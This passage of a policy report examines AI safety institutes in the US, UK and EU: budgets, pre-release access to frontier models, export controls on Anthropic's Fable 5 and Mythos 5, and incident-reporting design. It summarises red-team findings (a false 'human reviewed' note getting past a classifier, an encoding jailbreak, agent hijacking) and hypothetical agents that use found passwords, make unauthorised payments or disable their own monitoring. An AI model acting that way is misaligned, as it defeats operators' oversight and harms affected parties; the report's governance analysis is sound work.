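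The draft would also override many state AI laws for three years, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). This provision caused much of the opposition. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected the 269-page draft within hours. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, while industry critics told the Examiner that the audits were too aggressive. Members of both parties were willing to vote for the center on its own, so tying it to a dispute over state laws puts it at some risk.

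Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a different plan in October. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes it as six principles without legislative text. NIST would set safety standards for frontier models, government and outside testers would examine the models continuously, and independent auditors would check that developers complied. A committee aide suggested that government experts could test whether models help people make biological and nuclear weapons, while outside testers could test whether agents deceive their operators. Cantwell has left the penalties to be negotiated later.

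Earlier in the year Cantwell co-sponsored S. 3952, a more modest bill by the Republican Todd Young to put the center into law and have it develop voluntary testing standards. A short law covering only the center therefore has supporters from both parties in both chambers. Congress could pass that first and debate audits and state laws later. Continuous testing would need far more money than anyone has yet authorised.

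### What three budgets would buy

A rough calculation can turn the American budget figures into people and tests. It rests on three assumptions:

- An expert costs $250,000 a year.
- A full test of one frontier model costs $1 million on top of staff time.
- The center spends half its money on experts and half on tests.

The estimate of $250,000 per expert is based partly on NIST's budget request, which includes 34 posts with an average salary of about $146,000. Benefits add 37 per cent, a rate inferred from NIST's figures, which brings the cost to about $200,000. The other $50,000 is a guess at the cost of equipment, travel, office space and security clearances. The $1 million per test is also a guess, meant to cover computing, contractors and outside specialists such as virologists.

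With $10 million, the center would spend $5 million on 20 experts and $5 million on five tests. The other budgets are larger.

| Annual budget | Origin of the figure | Experts | Full tests a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Maximum appropriated for 2026 | 20 | 5 |
| $20 million | Authorised by H.R. 9363 | 40 | 10 |
| $100 million | Obernolte's withdrawn amendment | 200 | 50 |

NIST's own plans are fairly close to the method's estimates. For the extra $16 million, the method gives 32 posts, and NIST is asking for 34. For the full $27 million, it gives 13 or 14 tests a year, while NIST expects to publish eight reports on frontier models in 2027 and twelve a year from 2029. The center can test a model without publishing the result, so this is only a loose check.

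If five leading developers each released four important models a year, the center would have 20 models to test. It could test five of them with $10 million and ten with $20 million. With $100 million it could test all 20 twice, once while the developer is using the model only internally and again before release, and have ten tests left for foreign models.

Small teams are also vulnerable to resignations. If twenty experts were divided evenly among hacking, biology, chemistry, uncontrolled agents and foreign models, each subject would have four people, and a team would lose a quarter of its staff if one resigned. Higher pay might prevent resignations but would shrink the teams. At $400,000 per expert, the $20 million budget would pay for 25 people instead of 40.

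The cap of 15 specially paid experts would also be more restrictive at a larger budget. Those experts would make up more than a third of the staff at $20 million but less than a tenth at $100 million. If Congress ever agrees to the larger sum, it will need to raise the cap too, or the center will have trouble hiring the people it most wants.

### Britain's institute has money but no statute

The UK's AI Security Institute has a much larger budget and staff, which puts it nearer the bottom row of the table than the top. Besides spending on staff and tests, it lists more than £15 million in research grants. It says it is designed like a start-up inside government. According to hey.paris, its early technical staff included senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They accepted lower pay, presumably because the institute could offer early access to models and some influence over ministers.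 The institute could lose either that access or that influence even if its budget stayed the same.

The British case is the best evidence that an institute can do well without a law. No statute required Anthropic to show the institute its Mythos and Fable models before release, but a minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that the institute was one of a handful of organisations to see them (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

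Ministers have not promised the institute a legal basis, despite several chances to do so. When an MP asked in July 2025 about statutory powers for the institute, Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, answered that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use. Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, gave much the same reply in October to a question about binding regulatory functions. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, repeated it in April and added that the institute's role is to build evidence for government.

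These answers address people who want the institute to regulate. They have little bearing on whether a body that only tests and advises should have a basis in law, and campaigners have sometimes combined the two ideas as well. The UK Parliament petition *Establish the AI Security Institute as a statutory body* asks for both a statutory institute and the power to block dangerous models. H.R. 9363 is useful to the British debate because it shows how to write a statute for an institute without making it a regulator.

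Figueiredo (2026), in *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say*, reported that speakers at an event in Parliament on 7 September 2026 called for a statutory footing for the institute and licences for advanced AI. In an unrelated letter the same day, the chair of the Commons Business and Trade Committee complained to the institute's director. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, said that MPs had asked for a meeting in July, and that the institute had left the request unconfirmed for almost two months and then proposed a date when members would be away. The institute appeared before MPs in October. The delay may have been just a mix-up during the institute's move between departments, but a statute with a fixed reporting duty would have spared the committee from having to press for a meeting.

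The Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill the same month, but the government would rather agree international principles first. *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published by the Prime Minister's Office on 30 November, sets out Andy Burnham's proposal for a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Britain would pursue it during its 2027 presidency of the G20. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham saw such principles as coming before a dedicated British law.

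This order makes some sense for rules on developers, because most developers are outside Britain. It makes less sense for the institute, because a law setting out its duties, budget reporting and hiring powers would impose nothing on foreign companies and would not need another government's consent. If the compact leads to independent checks, Britain will need a body that can still carry them out after the prime minister who proposed the compact has left office.

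### Signs that an institute is fragile

Frequent changes of leader are the easiest sign to spot. Chris Fall resigned as director of the US center in July 2026 after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). His acting replacement was Arvind Raman (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*), who already had the whole of NIST to run. The center still had no permanent leader in November. A developer deciding whether to show it a secret model could not know who would be in charge by the time the model was released. H.R. 9363 sets a three-month deadline for appointing the first director but none for replacing one who leaves.

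An institute is also fragile if a press release can change its task. In late May 2025, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) described an early draft of the American announcement that kept most of the institute's responsibilities. Days later the final version had a different name, without the word "safety", so staff and developers had no settled text to rely on. At an awards ceremony that same week, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had described a place where people could ask "Is this a safe model?", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

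Dependence on developers for computing power is harder to see from outside. A developer that supplies the computers may be able to watch what the testers try, and can slow or end the work. NIST's request for an extra $16 million includes about $1.8 million for equipment, which would not buy much of the hardware that frontier models need. Britain's public supercomputers help its institute do its own research and test open-weight models, but rarely help with closed models. A new director would benefit from working out which tests could continue for a month if every developer withdrew its help.

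Some movement of staff between the institute and the firms it tests is healthy, because an institute that refused to hire from developers would have few people who had ever trained a frontier model. But a tester may go easy on a former employer, or on the company they hope will hire them next. H.R. 9363 would have the commerce secretary advise Congress on using temporary staff from outside government, but it adds no conflict-of-interest rules to general federal ethics law.

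An institute can limit this by making new staff sell their shares in AI developers and keeping them off tests of a former employer's models for a year or two. Anyone negotiating for a job with a developer should have to disclose it and stop working on that developer's tests at once. A long ban on joining developers after leaving the institute would be safer still, but people who have already taken a pay cut to work there might not accept it. Publishing how many staff arrive from each developer and how many leave for one would cost almost nothing, and would let a legislature see whether the institute was coming to serve mainly as training for future employees of the companies it tests.

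## Getting information from firms before a model is released

Before releasing a model, a developer can still retrain it, add safeguards or delay the launch. Problems are harder to fix once customers depend on the model, and nobody can recall an open-weight model that people have downloaded. An institute therefore needs information early, but in most countries companies have no duty to provide it.

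### What the institute needs to know

The institute needs to know what the model can do, how well its safeguards hold, what the developer's own tests showed, how secure the model is against theft, and how the developer plans to release it.

| Subject | What to ask for | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | A version with the safeguards switched off | Testers mistake a refusal for an inability |
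| Safeguards | The version customers will get, with details of how its filters work | Testers cannot tell which defence failed, or why |
| Test results | Everything the developer's tests found, including tests it abandoned | The institute sees only the flattering results |
| Security | Who can reach the model's weights, the files that make it run | A thief removes the safeguards the institute has just approved |
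| Planned deployment | Who will get the model, when, and with which tools | The institute tests a chatbot and the firm releases an agent |

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a single reporting framework that names the recipients for each kind of information. A developer would tell only the government about training runs, computing power and expected uses, because competitors could exploit those details. It would share information about risks and safeguards with the government, independent experts and other developers. Developers would receive information from the others only if they contributed their own, which would give firms a reason to join.

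Kolt and colleagues admit that safety information and commercially sensitive information overlap. For example, a new way of making a model follow instructions is a safety measure and may also make a better product. A firm could use this overlap to call almost anything a trade secret. An institute can avoid much of this dispute by promising, when it asks for the information, to agree with the firm later on what it may share.

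Kolt and colleagues also say that firms should trust a government body with such reports only if it has good security, technical skill, the authority to act on what it learns, and independence. The UK institute has the skill but no legal authority over developers, and White House involvement has weakened the US center's independence. Kolt and colleagues suggest that different agencies could receive different reports, so a cybersecurity agency might get the hacking results. That makes sense if the agencies share what they learn. Otherwise no agency will see the model's overall risk, and each may consider the part it sees tolerable.

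### Public documents

The weakest way to get information from developers is to read what they publish. Most leading developers release a model card or system card with each major model, describing its training, test results and intended uses. In 2024 Kolt and colleagues proposed a framework that would require developers to disclose certain information, and noted that the makers of GPT-4, Claude 3, Llama 2 and Gemini already disclosed some of it.

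A developer that publishes documents about its model gains credibility with customers and controls the wording. It can leave out whatever the law does not require, including a test that went badly. A firm that publishes nothing mostly risks criticism, although California and the EU now require some of these documents.

Cards usually come out on launch day, which is a bigger problem than what they omit. An institute can still use a card as a list of claims to check. When Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model in June 2026, it said publicly that somebody would probably one day find a universal jailbreak, one that works on a wide range of subjects. An institute could respond by measuring how much time and skill such a jailbreak would take, which is more useful than asking whether one exists.

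### Voluntary agreements

The US center has had testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024, and the UK institute also relies on developers' consent. Good agreements provide much more than access to the model. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how the company gave government testers the scores from its classifiers, the filters that judge whether a request or reply is harmful. Testers learn very little from a failed attack if they see only "blocked", but with the scores they can see when an attack almost got through, adjust it and try again.

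Anthropic also found that long collaborations exposed more complex flaws than single evaluations did, and it was in daily contact with the testers at critical times. This is a good argument against a small institute trying to test every new model, because five weeks on one developer's safeguards may be worth more than one week on each of five developers' safeguards.

Firms get free, skilled testing from people who may know about classified threats. They can also tell customers that a government has examined the model. But the benefits are uncertain enough that Law360's *Trump's AI Cyber Directive Leaves Cos. Guessing At Upside* reported doubts about whether voluntary testing could work. A firm can withhold anything the agreement doesn't cover, choose which models to submit, and submit a model too late for the institute to do much with it. If the firm stops cooperating, the institute can complain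 or tell ministers.

The newest American agreement would add private auditors. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the White House in September 2026 and have since agreed to deadlines for carrying it out (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due a month later.

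The accord is voluntary, and the companies have set no date for the auditors to finish. Auditors could still become a valuable source for an institute, since they may see internal records that testers never do. But their contracts would have to let them send their findings to the institute without the company editing them first.

### The American order of June 2026

The most detailed plan for voluntary access is in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June. It gave agencies 60 days to set up a process with four steps:

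1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop a classified way of measuring how good AI models are at hacking, and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building reaches that level. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting CISA, defence officials and two White House advisers.
3. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The government has to protect the developer's secrets during that time.
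4. The developer and the government together choose the partners that will get the model early, so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The order also states that none of this authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", so a developer can decline to take part without breaking the order.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, and the order puts no limit on how long the partners have the model to themselves. The public launch can therefore come more than 30 days after the government gets the model. A developer that offered a model to the government on 1 March might release it to banks and utilities on 31 March and to the public in May. An earlier draft allowed the government 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*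 (2026).

The process also covers less than an AI safety institute normally would. The benchmark measures only hacking skills, so a model that is poor at hacking but could help someone make a pathogen would not qualify. The US center has only a minor role, through the Commerce Department, which the other agencies must consult. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* cites reports that officials had pushed to keep national security work on AI with the traditional security agencies. Those agencies know more about real attacks, but the arrangement leaves the government's specialist AI testers outside the main testing process.

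Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the agencies had finished the framework by the August deadline, but the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found it still unpublished on 10 September, and it had not appeared by mid-October. The government has a good reason to keep the test questions secret, because a developer could train a model to do badly on them and an attacker could learn from them. Hiding the procedure is much harder to justify, because developers need to know how long a decision takes and whom to ask to reconsider it, and this information would not help an attacker.

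### Pressure through contracts and security powers

A voluntary request can be hard to refuse when the government making it is also a customer. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, note that the June order has no penalty for firms that decline to take part. But they expect that these firms may find it harder to win government contracts, get early access to federal cybersecurity resources or become trusted partners for other firms' models. A company with large public contracts therefore has more to lose by refusing than one that sells mostly to consumers.

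The firm can still withhold anything the government does not know to ask for. It also has to guess the consequences of refusing a request, since nobody has published them. Anthropic's experience may have influenced other companies' guesses. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Defense Department has fought in court since February 2026 to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a contract dispute.

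In June the government used a much stronger tool on the same company. Anthropic released Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5 on 9 June, after the US government and the UK institute helped test Fable's safeguards. Three days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The rule applied even to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

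Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company believed the cause was a jailbreak that consisted mainly of asking Fable to read some software and fix its flaws. It said the examples it had seen exposed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other companies' public models could also find. Anthropic argued that recalling a model over such a finding would stop nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to every company.

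On 26 June the government let selected American organisations that run critical infrastructure use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it withdrew the controls on both Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. By then Anthropic had worked with officials on a new classifier. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that the classifier blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases, and that researchers at Amazon had found the flaw.

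The legal basis for the letter was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or code, as a controlled technology. The department had also advised companies three times between 2009 and 2014 that letting a foreigner use software remotely was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests at least some members thought it lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to have the letter struck down.

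On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes the company as saying it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default". According to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

### Whether this is licensing

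In *The Many Open Questions* (2026), an article for the legal site Lawfare, Adam Conner calls the result a de facto licensing system. He makes the argument at greater length for the Center for American Progress, the liberal think tank where he works. In his view, no single step created the system, but the government now sets the standard a model must meet and decides who gets it early and when the public can have it. The controls on Anthropic showed other developers what might happen if they said no. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the centre-right Foundation for American Innovation, reached nearly the same conclusion in June, so the complaint is not purely partisan.

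The administration describes these events differently. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement, and officials presented the action against Anthropic as a decision about two particular models. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) reports a concern that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere could misuse advanced models. In Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, says the controls ended after his department reviewed the risk of the models reaching the wrong hands. A temporary control on a dangerous product does not have to mean that every later product needs permission.

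Conner's argument is the stronger one for June and July, when two leading developers both waited for the government before releasing a model widely. It is less clear that the arrangement would survive a refusal. If a developer turned down a request and released its model without consequences, "licensing" would look like an exaggeration. But the word also makes the arrangement sound fairer to firms than it is. A proper licensing system has published conditions, a deadline for the decision and a right of appeal, and a firm asked to delay a launch under the secret framework cannot count on any of them.

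The two sides disagree less about whether the government should have the power to restrict models. Conner accepts that it may sometimes need to do so and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Anthropic also says the government should be able to block unsafe releases. Both want a law requiring officials to follow a transparent process, and Conner also wants court review. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* notes that the order already provides a government benchmark for telling when a model has become dangerous, which such a law would need.

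The threat of a sudden ban could make firms as guarded with testers as the threat of a fine would, so an institute has its own reason to care about the outcome. Another company's researchers found the flaw that led to the June controls and shared it with what was effectively Anthropic's regulator. The next developer to find a similar problem in its own model may want to fix it quietly before telling anyone in government.

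### The European Commission's legal powers

The European Commission can require AI firms to provide much of the information that other governments can only request. The Next Web reported in August 2026, in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, that the Commission's new powers over general-purpose models had taken effect on 2 August. It can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

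Under the AI Act, the Commission's AI Office normally starts by requesting documents. If those do not show whether the provider is complying with the law, or if the office suspects a Europe-wide risk, it can evaluate the model itself and bring in outside experts. It can request access to the source code as well as the running model. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses access or supplies misleading information, and it can restrict the model's availability on the European market or withdraw it.

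A firm that complies can keep selling in a very large market. It must provide whatever the Commission properly demands, but it may volunteer nothing else. The threat of a ban works only on firms that want to sell in Europe, and a firm could decide to release a model there late or never.

The Commission's powers under the Act are weaker before a model is released. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so the Commission may struggle to demand access to a model that a firm is still testing. However, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning, possibly during training, that a model will meet the Act's test for systemic risk. The Commission can therefore know that a powerful model is coming without having a clear right to examine it. An institute that relies on voluntary access may see the same model months before the Commission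 does.

Levi and colleagues called the American approach "comparatively light-touch" next to the European one. That fairly described the June order, but ten days later the Commerce Department made a company switch off two models within hours, without publishing any test. The European Commission can impose larger fines, but its procedure is much slower. European rules are stricter for developers but easier to plan for.

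### What early access has produced

The best-documented success involves ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can use websites on a person's behalf. OpenAI described the case in September 2025 in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems*. Early access to the product helped staff at the US center understand how it worked, and they later attacked the released version. They found two new security flaws. An attacker who combined these with a trick that hijacked the agent could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. The attack succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

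Anthropic reported similar results from its work with the American and British institutes. Testers got a harmful request past an early classifier by adding a false note that a human had reviewed it, and Anthropic fixed the flaw. The testers also built a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges by encoding them. Anthropic redesigned part of its defences in response, because a patch for that one encoding would not have stopped others.

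These cases show why an institute should test safeguards as well as capabilities. If testers find that a false note defeats the filter, an engineer can work on a fix that week, whereas finding that a model is good at chemistry leaves the developer with a hard choice about whether to release it.

Testing of Fable 5 had more mixed results. Government testers, private firms and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours on its safeguards before the launch and found no universal jailbreak. Within days of the launch, however, the US government had heard about the narrower jailbreak that the Amazon researchers found. Anthropic could fairly reply that it had never promised to stop every narrow jailbreak. Even so, a minister who hears that an institute has tested a model should not assume that nobody will get past its safeguards.

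After Anthropic added the new classifier, researchers at the US center tested it and called the safeguards "extraordinarily strong", according to the company, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. This would carry more weight if the center had published the test. Most of the evidence for early access comes from developers, who have more reason to publicise flaws they fixed quickly than flaws they left alone. The UK institute publishes some of its results, including cyber tests. Neither institute is known to publish how many flaws it reports to firms and how many the firms fix, which would be the most useful figures for judging whether testing works.

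Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* describes work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for jailbreak severity. An agreed scale might have helped in June, when Anthropic and the government drew opposite conclusions from the same report. An institute would be well suited to help write the scale, since it neither sells models nor decides whether to ban them.

### How an institute can lose access

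The UK institute's access depended on the US government as well as on the developers. Politico revealed on 24 September 2026 that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let American agencies test new models before the UK institute did. Deccan Chronicle published a Reuters report on the request the next day, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, adds that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg and that it came from the Office of the National Cyber Director.

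Anthropic had already kept its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month the company had not submitted a model. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, publicly acknowledged that it had not had access.

The White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners got the models. This is reasonable when a model is good at finding ways into computers, because every extra organisation with a copy or a login is another target for thieves. But testing in sequence can leave the second tester no time before release. If the American review took the full 30 days and the developer launched the next morning, the British could only test the model after it was on sale.

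A senior official told Politico that American review came first "because they're American companies", and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account of June, in which both the UK institute and the US government worked on Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. The policy seems likely to have been newer or looser than the official suggested, though the Americans may have started a few days earlier.

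On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped the request. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), repeated this without comment from the White House or either company. But the testing framework was still secret, and Conner says outsiders cannot tell whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The administration could make a similar request about the next model that alarms it.

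The June export controls were potentially worse for the institute than the September request. They covered every foreign national, which would have included British government testers, and the company had to comply. A voluntary agreement between an institute and a developer cannot override an order from the developer's government.

An institute outside the United States can still prepare. It could seek an agreement with the US government for both countries' testers to work on a model at the same time, which would address the security concern better than a developer's promise. Its contracts with firms could require them to say when they are holding a model back and, where the law allows, who asked them to. It can also practise on open-weight models, which no government can withdraw once they are public. These are usually some months behind the best closed models, so they are a poor substitute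 for access. But a team that has practised on them will lose less time when access returns.

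## Setting the rules for reporting incidents

An institute that tests models before release still misses much of what happens inside a developer's laboratory, and most of what a model does once the public has it. Incident reports can cover both if the rules make clear who must report what, to whom and how quickly. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) found that by July 2025 only China and the European Union had made reporting compulsory for general-purpose AI. California has since done so, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the beginning of 2027.

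### Seven choices

Wei and Heim, who completed their study at the research organisation RAND, divide the design of a reporting system into seven choices.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning from failures, or holding firms accountable for them |
| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, outside experts, firms, their employees, governments |
| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights |
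| How far the risk has materialised | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm |
| Compulsion | Voluntary, or required by law |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous |
| What follows a report | Information sharing, disclosure, an audit, regulatory action |

The hypothetical coding agent that found a supplier's password shows how a risk materialises. The agent's tendency to use any password it finds is a hazard. The hazard becomes a situation when the firm sets the agent to work on a machine full of old logs. It is a near miss if the agent tries an expired password, and a harm event if the agent gets in and deletes files. Wei and Heim call hazards and situations "issues", and use "incident" only for near misses and harm events.

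### What nine other industries suggest

Wei and Heim then looked at how nine American industries handle these choices: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare.

A government has to choose the goal of its incident reporting system first, because the goal determines much of the system's design. Few systems try to serve both learning and accountability, since the two usually call for opposite designs. People who expect a fine will not volunteer their mistakes, but a regulator that promises never to use reports for enforcement loses a source of evidence. A government that wants both learning and accountability may therefore need two systems.

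Experience in other industries favours taking reports from many kinds of people. One study estimated that 91 per cent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft were reported to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator. Most reports came through one system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff filed 7 per cent of the reports and added details to another 7 per cent that somebody else had filed.

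The first person to notice a problem with an AI product may be a customer, who is unlikely to think of telling a government. In a European poll about faulty products, 81 per cent of consumers with a problem told the retailer or service provider and only 10 per cent told a public agency. An institute will therefore hear about many failures only if the company selling the product has a working complaints channel and passes on what it learns.

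Wei and Heim found that most reporting systems do not take both safety and rights reports. Safety and security reports also need different handling. Other firms need the details of a safety hazard, where the AI system could harm people, so that they can avoid it. The details of a security flaw, which exposes the system to harm by people, may help an attacker. One office can still receive every type of report if it separates them on arrival.

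Most incidents that people can learn from are near misses. In one hospital study, 82 per cent of reported safety incidents did no harm and under 1 per cent did major harm. Another medical estimate is that near misses happen up to 300 times as often as harmful incidents. Near-miss reporting is usually voluntary, and safety researchers agree that firms and staff should not be punished for reporting their own near misses.

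Mandatory reporting mostly covers serious harm. Hospitals, airlines and makers of medical devices must report certain deaths, injuries and malfunctions. Device manufacturers file an estimated 90 per cent of the reports in the US drug regulator's central database because the law requires them to.

Voluntary systems have a more mixed record. The most admired is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the FAA. It has received more than two million reports since 1975, partly because NASA does not regulate airlines. But when the rail regulator set up a similar system, also run by NASA, only 23 of about 800 American railway companies took part, and some of those left because they thought it was ineffective.

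Vague rules and loopholes encourage companies to evade reporting. American carmakers faced unclear requirements about which documents on defects they had to hand over. They denied that defects existed or affected safety, and one later recalled vehicles for exactly the problem its regulator had identified. Some states excused companies from reporting the theft of encrypted data, and companies said nothing even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 per cent in states that closed this loophole.

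Anonymity matters most for individuals, who often stay silent because they fear reprisals. Most compulsory reporting systems for companies identify the company, at least to the authority, because investigators may need to ask follow-up questions.

An incident report is only useful if somebody investigates it and then checks that the resulting changes work. AI has no agreed methods for this yet. It also helps if the information is collected in one place. In American cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of them duplicates, which makes it hard to combine the results. Pesticide reporting also involves many offices, but its local, state and national systems form a chain. In such a chain, each office can handle minor cases itself and pass on only what others could use.

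These lessons come from American practice, and Wei and Heim did not weigh the benefits of reporting against its drawbacks. Their study is better evidence of how reporting systems fail than of whether an AI reporting system would succeed.

### What counts as a control incident

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) makes the most careful attempt to define the new kind of failure, the control incident. Published in October, it sets out ten voluntary practices for firms that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents. In a control incident, an agent does something significant that nobody instructed it to do and that breaches a limit its operator set. The limit may define the task or keep humans in charge, and it can be implicit. The incident can happen in development, testing or use, and it counts even if it affects no outsider.

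A cybersecurity incident threatens the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a computer system, or breaks security rules. The agencies explain that an AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a system or its information is the target of a cybersecurity incident. Some examples show that one event can be both.

| Event | Control incident? | Cybersecurity incident? |
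|---|---|---|
| An agent uses a password it found to enter a supplier's server and delete files | Yes | Yes |
| An agent makes payments nobody authorised | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Hidden text on a web page directs an agent to send out customer records | No | Yes |
| A thief copies a model's weights | No | Yes |

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent will read. The definition of a control incident excludes what the agent does in response, because somebody instructed it, even though that person had no right to. It also excludes the actions of a model with a backdoor that someone built in deliberately. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, notes that such attacks can produce the same headlines as control incidents but are very different events.

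The exclusion makes the reports easier to learn from. A firm whose agent obeyed an attacker needs better protection against planted instructions, while a firm whose agent broke into a server on its own initiative has to change the agent, its task or its surroundings. Mixing the two kinds of incident would also make it hard to tell whether agents are becoming more likely to overstep their limits unprompted.

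But the boundary will be hard to apply on the first day, when a firm may not know whether its agent read something malicious. A firm could also blame an injection to avoid reporting a control incident. An agent might even follow a planted instruction and go much further than the attacker asked. The agencies deal with part of this by saying only that an instructed action is not the *primary* cause of a control incident. A reporting office could deal with the rest by accepting reports of both kinds of incident and classifying them after the investigation.

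The agencies define a control near miss as an event that did not become a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Wei and Heim instead define a near miss as an event that could have done harm but did not. If an agent switched off its own monitoring for an hour and then did nothing else, Wei and Heim would probably call this a near miss because nobody was harmed, while under the federal definition it would already be a control incident. A legislature that wants firms to report "near misses" therefore has to say which definition it means, or firms will choose the one that requires fewer reports.

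### What the agencies ask of firms

Well before anything goes wrong, firms should give agents only the access they need, restrict how agents communicate with one another, and build a quick way to shut them down. They should assume that agents will often find and exploit weak points. They should also decide in advance what counts as an incident or a near miss, rehearse their response, and set up a channel for outsiders to report problems.

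Once agents are running, firms should monitor them and check that the monitoring is reliable. If an incident happens, they should stop the activity, preserve the evidence and strengthen their containment before restarting the agents. Hoefer adds that the guidance calls for logs that nobody can alter without detection, a reconstruction of what the agents did, an analysis of the root cause and a report afterwards. Without those records, even a firm that wanted to report candidly might have little information to share.

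The last three practices cover reporting itself. Firms should coordinate with affected people and organisations, notify the government and share information publicly. According to Hoefer, the guidance sets up channels for reporting both incidents and near misses to NIST, the NSA and CISA.

The guidance is weakest on severity. The agencies want firms to score the severity of incidents, and some of the practices may apply only to incidents that are severe enough, but the agencies have left a common scoring system to future work. Until one exists, a firm that rates its own incident as minor may be following the guidance as it understands it, and two firms' reports will be hard to compare.

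### The binding rules

No federal law in the United States clearly requires a firm to report an agent that escapes its limits, as Fischer and Presta (2026) point out in *AI Goes Off Script*, an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis. Existing reporting duties come from US states and the European Union.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
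| Trigger | A "critical safety incident", mostly involving death, injury or catastrophe | Essentially the same | A "serious incident": death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
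| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; in an emergency, police or another suitable authority | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
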